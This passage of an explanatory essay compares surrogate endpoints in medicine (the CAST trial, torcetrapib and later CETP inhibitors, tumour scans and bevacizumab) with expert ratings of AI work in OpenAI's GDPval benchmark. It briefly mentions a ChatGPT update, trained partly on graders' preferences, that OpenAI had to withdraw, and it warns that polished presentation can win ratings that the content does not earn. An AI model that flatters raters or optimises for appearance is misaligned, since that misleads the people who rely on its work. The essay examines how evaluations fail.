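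Doctors then tried the drugs on each patient without blinding. To continue, a patient had to tolerate a drug that cut extra beats by at least 80% and short runs of rapid beats by at least 90%. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had started this screening and 1,727 (75%) had passed. The researchers randomly assigned those 1,727 to an active drug or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which.

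Screening made CAST an unusually direct test of the surrogate. In an ordinary trial, a drug can fail to save lives because it doesn't suppress the beats in enough people, but CAST excluded anyone whose beats the drugs didn't suppress. The screening had no placebo group, however, so if a patient died during it, nobody could tell whether the drug was responsible.

### The deaths

The independent safety board reviewed the data on 11 April 1989, and the investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial that month. They published the first results in *Preliminary report* (1989), and Echt and colleagues published the final count two years later. In both reports, patients had been in the trial for an average of ten months.

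| Report | Outcome | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Deaths from any cause | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| 1989 | Deaths from arrhythmia and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) |
| 1991 | Deaths from any cause | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |
| 1991 | Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| 1991 | Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
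| 1991 | Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |

In the final figures, which pool encainide and flecainide, the drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. For flecainide alone, the official warning in the drug database DrugCentral lists 16 deaths or non-fatal cardiac arrests among 315 patients, compared with 7 among 309 on placebo. That difference could just about be due to chance (p is roughly 0.06), so the case against flecainide depends partly on its similarity to encainide.

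Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, report that the drug companies' own records of more than 3,000 patients had shown no sign of the problem. This is probably in part because heart attack survivors often die anyway, so without a placebo group, a death caused by the drug looks like one caused by the disease. Pratt and Moye also point out that the harm continued throughout the trial, so watching patients closely in the first days of treatment would not have caught it.

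The patients who responded to the drugs were also already at unusually low risk. CAST's placebo group died of arrhythmia about as rarely as heart attack survivors in earlier trials who had no arrhythmia. Patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress were less likely to die of arrhythmia than patients whose beats were hard to suppress. A doctor would therefore have seen that patients whose beats disappeared tended to live, and could easily have credited the drug. Suppression of extra beats was associated with survival across patients, even though the drugs that suppressed them increased deaths.

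The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, and the screening was now blind and had a placebo group. This improvement mattered because the excess cardiac deaths on moricizine came in the first two weeks. The investigators stopped that trial early too (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992).

### How the drugs may have killed

Encainide and flecainide block sodium channels, which help carry the electrical signal through the heart muscle. This suppresses stray beats but also slows the signal. If part of the muscle is short of blood, a slowed signal can circle back into tissue that has just recovered from the previous beat and set off fibrillation.

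The events in CAST fit this explanation. Similar numbers of patients on the drugs (131) and on placebo (129) either died suddenly or had a non-fatal sign of poor blood supply to the heart, such as chest pain or another heart attack. But 55 of the events on the drugs were fatal, compared with 17 on placebo. The drugs seem to have caused patients to die in episodes they would otherwise have survived.

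The risk also varied with the type of heart attack. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* cites a relative risk of death of 8.7 among CAST patients whose heart attack had not left a Q wave (a mark on the heart tracing) and 1.7 among those whose attack had. Attacks without a Q wave tend to leave more living muscle that can lose its blood supply again. According to *Narrow therapeutic index drugs*, flecainide caused dangerous rhythms in dogs at ordinary treatment concentrations if the blood supply had just been cut off, but only at concentrations about 20 times higher if the damage had healed. A subgroup analysis and a dog experiment are not proof, and Echt and colleagues described the mechanism as unknown.

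The number of people the drugs killed outside the trial is also unclear. The journalist Thomas Moore, in his 1995 book *Deadly Medicine*, estimated tens of thousands. National death rates from coronary disease seem to rule out 6,000 or more extra deaths a year, but not a smaller number. Many of the 200,000 users had never had a heart attack, so CAST's death rates don't apply to them. Doctors still prescribe flecainide for other rhythm problems, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they wrongly extended CAST's result to heart patients unlike those in the trial.

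### Statins and torcetrapib

In 1987, the year CAST began enrolling, the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first statin because it lowered LDL cholesterol, the kind that builds up in artery walls. Nobody showed that statins saved lives until 1994, when a Scandinavian trial reported results for simvastatin in 4,444 people with heart disease. The drug lowered LDL by 35%, and over about five years 8% of the patients taking it died, compared with 12% on placebo.

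Later trials made LDL one of the best-tested surrogates in medicine. In 2010, the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration pooled 26 statin trials with about 170,000 participants. Each 1 mmol/L reduction in LDL (about 39 mg/dL) cut heart attacks, strokes and similar events by about a fifth, and deaths from any cause by about a tenth.

People with more HDL cholesterol have less heart disease, and in large American studies each extra 1 mg/dL was associated with a 2 to 3% lower risk. Torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug, blocks CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to LDL particles. This raises HDL and lowers LDL, so by both measures the drug should have helped.

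The ILLUMINATE trial tested this in 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease. All of them took the statin atorvastatin, and half also took torcetrapib. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports that after a year, HDL in the torcetrapib group had risen 72.1% and LDL had fallen 24.9%.

Torcetrapib raised HDL by about 35 mg/dL. If each 1 mg/dL lowered the risk of heart disease by 2%, that rise would have roughly halved the risk (0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49), although no study had observed the effect of so large a change. The drug also lowered LDL by about 0.5 mmol/L, which should have prevented about 12% of major cardiovascular events, based on the evidence from statins. Instead, major cardiovascular events were 25% higher on torcetrapib than in the comparison group (hazard ratio 1.25, 95% CI 1.09 to 1.44). Deaths were 58% higher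 (hazard ratio 1.58, 95% CI 1.14 to 2.19), with 93 on torcetrapib and 59 in the comparison group. Pfizer had planned for an average follow-up of 4.5 years, but the trial ended after a median of 550 days, as NEJM Clinician reports.

Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mmHg. Earlier trials had shown some rise, and the investigators expected it to explain part of the harm. But the patients whose pressure had risen most had lower mortality than the others, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010). This doesn't rule out blood pressure as a cause of the harm, because nobody assigned patients at random to a larger or smaller rise, and those with a larger rise may have been healthier to start with.

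Aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt, also rose in patients taking torcetrapib and is a more likely cause. Rader (2007) noted that aldosterone harms blood vessels directly as well as raising blood pressure. Among patients taking torcetrapib, those whose potassium had fallen by more than the median had a higher risk of death, and too much aldosterone typically lowers potassium. Still, Barter and colleagues could not rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful.

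In an ultrasound trial of 910 patients, adding torcetrapib to a statin raised average HDL above average LDL, which no major trial had achieved before, but it had no effect on the volume of fatty plaque in the patients' arteries, MDedge reported. Plaque volume is closer to the true endpoint than cholesterol is, and it was the better surrogate here because it correctly showed no benefit, though it did not show that the drug increased deaths.

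### Later drugs that block CETP

If torcetrapib failed only because of its effect on aldosterone, a drug with the same target but without that effect should have worked. Three companies each tested such a drug in large trials.

| Drug | Trial | Patients | HDL | LDL | Hazard or rate ratio for main heart events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | ILLUMINATE, 2007 | 15,067 | +72% | −25% | 1.25 |
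| Dalcetrapib | dal-OUTCOMES, 2012 | 15,871 | +31 to 40% | Little change | 1.04 |
| Evacetrapib | ACCELERATE, 2017 | 12,092 | +133% | −31% | 1.01 |
| Anacetrapib | REVEAL, 2017 | 30,449 | +104% | −18% (all non-HDL cholesterol) | 0.91 |

None of the three later drugs in torcetrapib's class raised deaths, which supports the view that the harm was specific to torcetrapib. But evacetrapib more than doubled HDL and made no difference to heart events. Only anacetrapib helped, lowering the share of patients with a major coronary event from 11.8% to 10.8% over about four years. The fall in non-HDL cholesterol is enough to explain a benefit of that size, so the doubling of HDL seems to have contributed little or nothing. Merck, its maker, decided not to seek approval for anacetrapib.

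Genetic evidence supports this. In 2012, Benjamin Voight and colleagues studied people who inherit a gene variant that raises HDL without much effect on other blood fats. Based on the usual correlation between HDL and heart attacks, carriers should have had 13% fewer heart attacks, but they had about as many as everyone else.

### What the correlation failed to show

CAST can't distinguish between two explanations. Extra heartbeats may be only a sign of a damaged heart, or they may cause some deaths, which the drugs prevented while causing more deaths of their own. Under either explanation, Bigger and colleagues' correlation was real and held after adjustment for other risk factors, but it still led to the wrong prediction about what would happen if doctors changed the marker. For HDL, the genetic evidence makes it more likely that the marker itself has little effect.

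The statin evidence was much stronger, because it came from randomised trials that changed LDL and counted deaths. But those trials tested only statins, and their results applied to only some of the other treatments that lower LDL. Ezetimibe lowers LDL differently, by blocking the absorption of cholesterol in the gut. In a 2015 trial of 18,144 patients, adding it to a statin prevented about as many heart attacks and strokes as the statin trials would predict, though it did not reduce deaths. Hormone therapy with oestrogen and progestin after the menopause also lowers LDL, but in the Women's Health Initiative, a large American trial, women taking it had more heart attacks than women on placebo.

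The difference is probably due to the treatments' other effects. Ezetimibe does little besides lower LDL, so the change in LDL reflects nearly all of its effect on heart disease. But LDL doesn't reflect hormone therapy's effect on blood clotting or torcetrapib's effect on aldosterone.

### Ratings across generations of models

Expert ratings may have tracked success across several AI models that improved mainly by knowing more and reasoning better. Like the statin trials, that record covers one class of intervention. It would be weak evidence that ratings track success for a model rated higher because it was trained on graders' preferences, a method that contributed to a ChatGPT update OpenAI had to withdraw.

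Deciding what belongs in the same class is hard even in medicine. Torcetrapib and anacetrapib block the same protein, yet torcetrapib increased deaths while anacetrapib prevented some heart attacks. Two models from one developer, with the same architecture and similar scores, could also differ in ways that matter to the client. Outsiders rarely know enough about how companies train their models to predict whether they will.

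The parallel is weak in one important respect, because an expert reads the whole deliverable and can object to anything in it, including a fault that nobody listed in advance. A cholesterol test measures one substance, so it could not have detected a rise in aldosterone. If a new training method makes a model invent sources, an expert who checks them will give the work a lower rating. Expert ratings should therefore remain valid for new kinds of model more reliably than a single marker does for new kinds of drug.

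That advantage applies only to faults the expert can see and takes the time to look for. The bankers who overlooked typed-in numbers had the whole spreadsheet in front of them. Doctors who prescribed encainide could examine the whole patient, but they missed the harm because it looked like the disease. Similarly, a wrong assumption in a financial forecast can go unnoticed because sound forecasts also turn out wrong.

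AI developers can also check far more easily than drug companies whether a surrogate still predicts the real outcome. The ILLUMINATE trial needed 15,067 patients and a year and a half, whereas a random sample of a few hundred pieces of a new model's work could reveal a large drop in how often highly rated work succeeds.

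## Tumour measurements and survival in cancer trials

In most cancer trials, the surrogate endpoint is a doctor's reading of a scan. This resembles an expert rating more than a laboratory measurement like cholesterol does. Cancer researchers have spent decades checking whether doctors agree on these readings and whether the readings predict how long patients live.

### What cancer trials measure

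The true endpoint is usually overall survival, the time from entering a trial to death from any cause. Trials often use one of three earlier measurements instead. The response rate is the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount, typically at least 30% in total diameter. Progression-free survival is the time until the cancer grows or spreads or the patient dies. For patients whose tumours have been surgically removed, disease-free survival is the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies.

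*Blinded Independent Central Review of PFS Endpoints* (Sargent, 2009) gives two advantages of progression-free survival: it is available sooner than overall survival, and it is unaffected by crossover, in which patients in the comparison group receive the new drug after their cancer has grown. Under accelerated approval, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets companies sell drugs based on such early endpoints, but it can withdraw approval if confirmatory trials fail. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* (Belin, Tan and colleagues, 2020) reports that more than a third of the trials behind FDA approvals from 2009 to 2013 had progression-free survival as a main endpoint.

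### How doctors decide that a cancer has progressed

Most trials of solid tumours use a set of rules called RECIST 1.1, which is much like a rubric. A reader picks up to five tumours to track and adds up their diameters. The cancer has progressed if the total rises at least 20% and at least 5 mm above its lowest point, if other tumours have clearly grown, or if a new one has appeared. The reader still has to judge which tumours to track, where each one ends and whether a faint spot is a new tumour.

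Experienced radiologists often disagree about the same scans. *What are RECIST 1.1 progressions made of?* (Beaumont, Cantini and colleagues, 2026) examined five lung cancer trials in which two radiologists independently read each patient's scans without knowing the treatment. They disagreed about whether or when the cancer had progressed in 39% of 1,718 patients. At least one radiologist judged that the cancer had progressed in 972 patients, and the two gave the same date for only 31% of these. About half of the disagreements were over timing, and the dates usually differed by a single treatment cycle. Others came from plain mistakes, such as measuring a collapsed part of the lung as tumour.

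### Bias, blinding and central review

Random disagreement makes a trial less precise, but bias can make a useless drug look effective. In an open-label trial, doctors know which treatment each patient is getting. A doctor who hopes the new drug works may wait for another scan before declaring that the cancer has grown. Blinding the doctors helps, although side effects can reveal which patients are taking the drug, much as a grader can recognise which AI model wrote a report by its style.

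Many trials therefore also send the scans to independent radiologists who don't know which treatment the patient received, a process called blinded independent central review. Both the FDA and the European Medicines Agency recommend it. But central review has its own bias. When the local doctor declares progression, the patient often stops treatment and has no further scans. If the central readers disagree, they have to count the patient as progression-free up to that point and then drop them from the analysis, even though the cancer was probably about to progress.

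*Setting the standard* (Goldmacher, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) compared local and central readings of scans in 39 trials of the cancer drug pembrolizumab. Most of the team work for Merck, which makes the drug. For 17.7% of 20,908 patients, local and central readers disagreed about whether the cancer had progressed. In two-thirds of these cases, only the local doctor had recorded progression. The disagreement rate was almost the same in open-label trials (17.8%) as in double-blind ones (17.6%), which suggests that most of the disagreement came from the difficulty of reading scans rather than from favouritism.

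These disagreements had little effect on the estimated benefit of a drug. *Meta-Analysis of 49 Roche Oncology Trials Comparing Blinded Independent Central Review (BICR)* (Lian, Fredrickson and colleagues, 2023) compared hazard ratios from local and central readings. A hazard ratio measures how fast patients on the new drug progress or die relative to the comparison group. The ratios from central readings were 4.4% higher on average, so a local estimate of 0.70 would become about 0.73. The gap was 6.2% in open-label trials and 1.4% in double-blind ones. Local and central readings agreed on statistical significance in 40 of 46 comparisons, but in five of the other six, the benefit was significant only in the local reading.

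Lian and colleagues worked for Roche or its subsidiary Genentech, which would save money if regulators stopped asking for central review. But *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* (Funada, Luo and colleagues, 2023), by a mostly academic group, found a similar gap. Across 92 reports, local hazard ratios were about 5% more favourable than central ones, though response rates did not differ on average. Only 62% of the reports that assessed progression both locally and centrally gave both results, so the true gap could be larger.

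The average effect is more reliable than the individual readings because errors that fall equally on both groups largely cancel. Trials without a comparison group lack this protection, and Dello Russo and Navarra (2022) found in *Local Investigators Significantly Overestimate Overall Response Rates* that local doctors overstate response rates in such trials. Similarly, bankers who often disagree about individual reports could still compare two AI models fairly if their errors don't favour either one. If they all prefer one model's style, collecting more ratings won't remove the bias.

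### Colon cancer after surgery

Even accurate scan readings would be a poor surrogate for survival if delaying the cancer's growth or return didn't help patients live longer. For colon cancer, there is good evidence that it does. After surgeons remove the tumour, many patients have chemotherapy to kill any remaining cancer cells, and trials of this chemotherapy traditionally followed patients for five years to count deaths.

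In *Disease-free survival versus overall survival as a primary end point*, Sargent, Wieand and colleagues (2005) tested whether three years of disease-free survival could replace five years of overall survival. They pooled the individual records of 20,898 patients from 18 randomised trials. Treatment effects on the two endpoints had a correlation of 0.92 across the trials' treatment comparisons, or a trial-level R² of about 0.85. The two endpoints led to the same statistical conclusion in 23 of 25 comparisons.

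The surrogate worked well because a returning cancer usually killed the patient soon afterwards. About 80% of the recurrences came within three years, and 91% of the patients whose cancer had returned by then died before five years. The median time from recurrence to death was 12 months, which left little time for later treatment to change the result. Better treatments for recurrent cancer could weaken the link between the surrogate and survival by keeping more of these patients alive.

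Sargent and colleagues limited their conclusion to chemotherapy based on the drug fluorouracil, and warned that a barely significant gain in disease-free survival might not produce a significant gain in overall survival. *Adjuvant Chemotherapy for Stage II Colon Cancer* reports that disease-free survival remained a valid surrogate for overall survival in a later analysis of eight trials from 1998 to 2009.

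Even so, it might fail the German test that requires the lower confidence limit of the correlation to be at least 0.85. If the 25 comparisons are treated as 25 equally reliable points, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.92 runs from about 0.82 to 0.96. An AI developer is unlikely to have both ratings and outcomes for 25 past model changes, let alone such a strong correlation between them.

### Bevacizumab in breast cancer

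Bevacizumab, which Genentech sells as Avastin, hinders the growth of the blood vessels that feed tumours. The FDA first approved it for advanced colorectal cancer in 2004. Genentech then sought approval for breast cancer that had spread, based on the E2100 trial. The trial compared the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel alone with paclitaxel plus bevacizumab in 722 patients. Adding bevacizumab delayed progression by a median of 5.5 months, but the difference in overall survival was not statistically significant.

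On 5 December 2007, the FDA's advisers voted 5 to 4 against approval. The agency nevertheless granted accelerated approval on 22 February 2008. Pazdur (2010), in *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication*, gives the condition for keeping it: two further trials, AVADO and RIBBON-1, had to show either a similar delay in progression or longer survival. Both trials were already under way, and they showed neither:

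| Trial | Chemotherapy | Extra months before progression (median) | Hazard ratio for progression or death | Hazard ratio for death (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2100 | Paclitaxel | 5.5 | 0.48 | 0.87 (0.72 to 1.05) |
| AVADO | Docetaxel | 0.9 | 0.62 | 1.00 (0.76 to 1.32) |
| RIBBON-1 | Taxane or anthracycline | 1.2 | 0.64 | 1.11 (0.86 to 1.43) |
| RIBBON-1 | Capecitabine | 2.9 | 0.69 | 0.88 (0.69 to 1.13) |

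Bevacizumab significantly delayed progression in every comparison, but it did not significantly reduce deaths in any of them. The size of the delay also predicted survival poorly. E2100 had the largest effect on progression and the capecitabine part of RIBBON-1 had the smallest, yet their hazard ratios for death were almost the same.

The advisers voted 12 to 1 for withdrawal in July 2010. Genentech asked for a hearing, after which the advisers again voted for withdrawal, 6 to 0, and the FDA revoked the approval on 18 November 2011. It had several reasons besides the survival results. Genentech had no evidence that the drug relieved symptoms or improved quality of life. *Regulatory withdrawal of medicines marketed with uncertain benefits* (Vitry, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) reproduces pooled results from the three trials, in which 37% of patients on bevacizumab had severe, life-threatening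 or fatal side effects, compared with 23% on chemotherapy alone. Pazdur also cited the "subjectivity in evaluating radiographs" as a reason the agency had wanted the first result confirmed.

That result probably overstated the treatment's effect, partly by chance. The investigators stopped E2100 early, after 65% of the planned events, and Pazdur warned that its estimate might be a "random high". A developer who stops collecting ratings as soon as a new model is clearly ahead will tend to overestimate its lead for the same reason.

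E2100 was open-label, so biased local readings are another possible explanation. But the blinded central review found a larger effect (a hazard ratio of 0.48) than the published result from the trial's own doctors (0.60, according to *Antiangiogenic therapy in breast cancer*). Central readers couldn't assess scans that were never taken, though, and Vitry and colleagues report that, in the review, data were incomplete for 10% of patients and 34% were lost to follow-up. In MERiDiAN, a later trial of the same two drugs, the median time before progression was only 2.2 months longer with bevacizumab than without it (11.0 months versus 8.8).

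Many patients were convinced that the drug had saved them. Around 450 people and organisations wrote to the FDA, most of them asking it to keep the approval, and some survivors called themselves "super-responders". Pazdur accepted that some patients might have benefited, but nobody could identify them, because every patient was also having chemotherapy. One member of a survivors' group told the hearing about women who had suffered terrible bleeding on the drug and were not there to testify. Customer reviews of an AI product can also leave out people it has harmed, since they may have stopped using it.

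### How often tumour measurements predict survival

According to Sargent, researchers had shown by 2009 that progression-free survival was a surrogate for overall survival in colon cancer but not in breast cancer, and the evidence for lung cancer was unclear. Later reviews found that strong relationships were uncommon. Healio's *Surrogate endpoints may not predict OS in oncology clinical trials* (2015) reports that Vinay Prasad and colleagues collected 65 published correlations between treatment effects on early endpoints and on overall survival. They rated 52% of the correlations as low (0.7 or less), 25% as medium and 23% as high (0.85 or more). Three of the 15 high correlations were for colorectal cancer after surgery.

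Researchers' conclusions can be more favourable than their data. Belin and colleagues reviewed 91 studies of progression-free survival, and in 47 of them the researchers concluded that it was a good surrogate. Only 24 of those 47 studies reported a trial-level R² of at least 0.6, and 15 had no quantitative support for the conclusion. Some had shown only individual-level surrogacy, meaning that patients who went longer without progression also lived longer.

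Response rates seem to be even worse surrogates. In *A systematic review of meta-analyses assessing the validity of tumour response endpoints*, Cooper, Tappenden and colleagues (2020) found across 63 studies that response rates had a weaker and more variable association with overall survival than with progression-free survival. An early measurement can thus predict the next one reasonably well but the final outcome poorly.

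### Whether patients feel better

A drug that delays progression without extending life could still be worth taking if it helped patients feel better, which researchers measure with quality-of-life questionnaires. A review of 38 randomised trials with 13,979 patients found no significant association between progression-free survival and quality of life, according to McMaster University's *Health-related quality of life overlooked in drug studies extending progression-free survival*. But the drugs delayed progression by only 1.9 months on average, so the review can't rule out that much longer delays improve quality of life.

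More recent evidence is mixed. *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs* covers 28 trials whose main endpoint was a surrogate. Seven of them (25%) showed a significant gain in survival and five (18%) showed an improvement in quality of life, which seven of the 28 had not assessed. Quality-of-life gains were also uncommon in the 39 trials that had overall survival as a main endpoint, with 12 (31%) reporting one.

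Tumour measurements did somewhat better in advanced lung cancer. *Analysis of phase III clinical trials in metastatic NSCLC* reports that 26 of the 60 trials in which a drug delayed progression (43%) also found better quality of life, compared with four of the other 21 (19%). Delaying progression may therefore improve patients' lives, although the difference could just about be due to chance, and most of the drugs that delayed progression showed no such improvement.

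### Faster access and missing evidence

The main argument for early endpoints is that patients with a fatal disease can't wait for perfect evidence. Measuring survival would have added two years to each colon cancer trial, and an effective drug could have saved lives in that time.

A trial can also fail to detect a real survival benefit. Suppose a new drug delays progression from 8 months to 11, and patients in both groups then live another 16 months. The drug extends life by three months, but the hazard ratio is about 0.73 for progression and only about 0.89 for death. By the usual standards, a trial would need roughly 300 progressions to detect the effect on progression and 2,300 deaths to detect the effect on survival.

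Crossover makes the effect on survival even harder to detect. *Bevacizumab and Breast Cancer* reports that 40% of patients in AVADO received bevacizumab as a later treatment, so some of the comparison group may have gained any survival benefit then. Crossover can't explain the result of E2100, which didn't allow it, but that trial's confidence interval still included a 28% reduction in the death rate. A survival result is still meaningful when patients cross over. If they live just as long when they receive the drug later, they could avoid its side effects in the meantime.

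Critics reply that the evidence meant to follow an early approval often doesn't arrive. *Overall Survival Benefits of Cancer Drugs Approved in China* examined 73 approved uses of cancer drugs with no documented survival benefit. For 34 of them, the evidence showed that there was no benefit, and for the other 39, the effect on survival was unknown or impossible to evaluate. For 35 of the 73, the researchers found no published study of whether the surrogate predicted survival.

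BMJ Evidence-Based Medicine (2019) calls for regulators to require endpoints that matter to patients, and to allow surrogates only for rare cancers and where researchers have validated them. Such a rule would delay some good drugs. But Ralph D'Agostino, who advised the FDA on bevacizumab, warned that routine approvals based on progression could make solid survival data difficult or impossible to obtain. Once doctors can prescribe a drug, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might not get it.

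Bevacizumab was a favourable case for conditional approval because both confirmatory trials had begun before the FDA granted it. Even so, the agency took three years and nine months from that approval to withdraw it, and around 17,000 women with advanced breast cancer were taking the drug when the withdrawal process began.

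## GDPval and professionals' blind comparisons of AI work

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 to measure how well AI models do paid office work. Professionals compare a model's deliverable with one by an experienced person in the same occupation, without knowing which is which, and the main result is the model's win rate. No client received the work, so GDPval has thousands of ratings but no true endpoint to check them against.

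### How GDPval works

Patwardhan and colleagues chose occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they picked the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. They used GPT-4o to classify each occupation's tasks as digital or non-digital, and counted an occupation as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, giving more weight to important and frequent tasks. The 44 selected occupations include lawyers, nurses, software developers and concierges, and workers in them earn a total of about $3 trillion a year.

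OpenAI then hired professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn work they had done into test tasks. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and the professional's own deliverable. In one, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii must write a staff manual on booking guest lodgings. Other people reviewed every task at least three times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, and OpenAI has published the requests and files for 220 of them, five per occupation.

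The 2025 results come from those 220 tasks. A professional from the task's occupation reads the request and the files, ranks unlabelled deliverables from models and a human, and explains the ranking in writing. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three professionals graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. With only five tasks per occupation, scores for single occupations are rough. The lowest score in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks as Well* (2025) is 2%, for audio and video technicians.

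### Agreement and blinding

Agreement between two experts grading the same deliverable averaged 71%. Patwardhan and colleagues scored a preference for the model as 1, a preference for the human as 0 and a tie as 0.5, and defined agreement as 1 minus the absolute difference between the two graders' scores. If one grader had a preference and the other called a tie, that counted as half an agreement.

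If every comparison had a right answer, graders never called a tie, and their mistakes were independent, 71% agreement would mean that each grader was right about 82% of the time (0.824² + 0.176² = 0.71). A majority of three graders would then be right about 92% of the time. Using more graders mostly averages out independent mistakes, but it doesn't correct for errors that most graders overlook.

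The blinding was incomplete. The researchers removed model names from the file names but left the style and content unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Even without recognising the company, a grader who guessed which version came from AI could be biased, lowering the win rate if they resent AI or raising it if they are impressed by it. Evaluators could check for this bias by asking graders to guess the source after each comparison, then comparing win rates for correct and incorrect guesses.

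OpenAI paid the graders and sells some of the models they judged, which is a reason for caution. However, the graders' pay did not depend on the results, and the best model in the first results came from OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

### Scores since 2025

In those first results, Claude Opus 4.1's work won or tied 47.6% of comparisons with the professionals' work. Scores have risen quickly since then. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* gives win-or-tie rates of 70.9% for GPT-5.2, 74.1% for GPT-5.2 Pro and 83.0% for GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* put GPT-5.5 at 84.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.3%. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.

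It is less clear who graded the newer models. On a later conference poster, Patwardhan and colleagues describe blind grading by experts and report that the top model won or tied about 74% of comparisons. This matches GPT-5.2 Pro's score, so experts probably graded the models up to and including that one. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.4, it described the tasks but not the graders. Who graded matters because GDPval also has an automated grader, which agrees less well with experts about OpenAI's stronger models than about other companies' models.

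Small gaps between the newer models also mean little. On a set of 220 tasks, the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 would be about four tasks.

A high GDPval score doesn't show that the work is ready to use. GPT-5.4 matched or beat professionals in 83% of GDPval comparisons, yet the bankers in the BankerToolBench study judged none of the model's work ready to send. The tasks differed, and investment banking may be unusually demanding. But the human versions in GDPval may not all have been ready to send either.

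Appearance may also explain some of the wins. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*, GPT-5 matched or beat professionals on 36% of spreadsheets but did much worse on plain text, where good layout can't help. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text tasks come from different occupations, so they may have been harder for the models.

A better test is to change the presentation and measure the effect on the win rate. The researchers gave GPT-5 a long prompt that included instructions to turn its pages into images and check them for formatting faults. They also let it fetch web pages and had another copy of GPT-5 choose the best of four attempts. Stray black squares, which had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. The win rate rose by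 5 percentage points. Some of that gain is real, because a client can't use a page full of black squares. But the test combined several changes, so it can't show how much of the gain came from better content.

A model's content can improve while its presentation gets worse. On a rival benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's analysis was better than its predecessor's, but its presentation was worse. A single win rate would combine the two changes.

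In their written reasons, graders cited factual errors in only 2 to 3% of the leading models' deliverables in 2025, and cited missing content and broken formatting more often. These figures may understate factual errors, because graders can only cite errors they notice, and a wrong number is much harder to notice than a missing section.

### When a draft saves time

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a model could save. In their simplest scenario, an expert asks the model for a draft, reviews it and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. The expected time is

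M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the time the model takes, R the time for the review, H the time the expert needs without AI, and w the chance that the draft is good enough. The researchers use the win rate for w and define it here as the share of outright wins, so ties count as failures. On average, H is 404 minutes and R is 109 minutes. M is under five minutes for GPT-5, so it hardly matters.

Trying the model first saves time only if its win rate is above about 27%, which is the review time (109 minutes) divided by the time the expert takes unaided (404 minutes). GPT-4o's win rate was 12.5%, so it would have slowed experts down. GPT-5's was 39%, so the expected time is 4.5 minutes for the model, 109 for the review and 0.61 × 404 for redoing failed work, or about 360 minutes in total. That is 44 minutes less than working unaided, a speed-up of 1.12 times. The expert's work costs $361 per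 task and the review costs $86, so GPT-5 lowers the expected cost to $307, a saving of $54.

The threshold depends on the estimate of H, which comes from professionals' own reports of how long the work took. Elsewhere in the paper, the average for the same 220 tasks is 9.5 hours instead of 6.7. Using that figure would lower the threshold to about 19%.

Better models save more time. With GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate of 84.9% and the same review time, the speed-up would be about 2.3 times. Even a model whose drafts were always good enough would reach only 3.6 times, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes on each review. To save more time than that, experts would have to review faster or stop reviewing some of the work.

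The published speed-ups match a calculation from averages. Such a calculation understates the time experts spend redoing failed work, because the models win less often on long tasks. Suppose half of the tasks take 100 minutes and GPT-5 wins 55% of them, while the other half take 708 minutes and it wins 23%. The averages are still 404 minutes and 39%. But because most of the failures are on long tasks, the expert spends an average of 295 minutes redoing work, instead of the 246 calculated from the averages. The expected total is about 409 minutes, slightly longer than the 404 minutes the work takes without AI.

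Patwardhan and colleagues also consider an expert who keeps asking GPT-5 for new drafts until one is good enough, and they estimate a speed-up of 1.39. This assumes that every attempt has the same 39% chance of success. If GPT-5 could always do 39% of tasks and never do the rest, retrying would never finish the other 61%. The researchers argue that their estimate is too low, since an expert would improve the request after each failure and get faster at reviewing. It is plausible both that experts improve in this way and that GPT-5 keeps failing at the same tasks, and only a study of experts at work could show which effect is larger.

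The formula also leaves out the time spent writing the request. GDPval's requests are detailed, and if an expert took 44 minutes to write one, using GPT-5 would save no time.

### What happens when reviewers miss errors

The formula assumes that the reviewer catches every bad draft. If reviewers catch only a share c of the drafts that lose to a human's, the expected time becomes

M + R + c × (1 − w) × H

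With c at 80%, GPT-5's speed-up rises from 1.12 to 1.30. A careless reviewer makes the model look more useful because nobody spends time redoing the bad work the reviewer misses. In this example, 12% of tasks end with someone using a draft worse than the expert's own work would have been.

Reviewers at work are also likely to miss more than GDPval's graders did. The graders had a professional's finished version next to the model's, so they could notice if the model had left out a tax or a warning about side effects. An expert who uses a model to avoid writing a draft has no such version to compare against.

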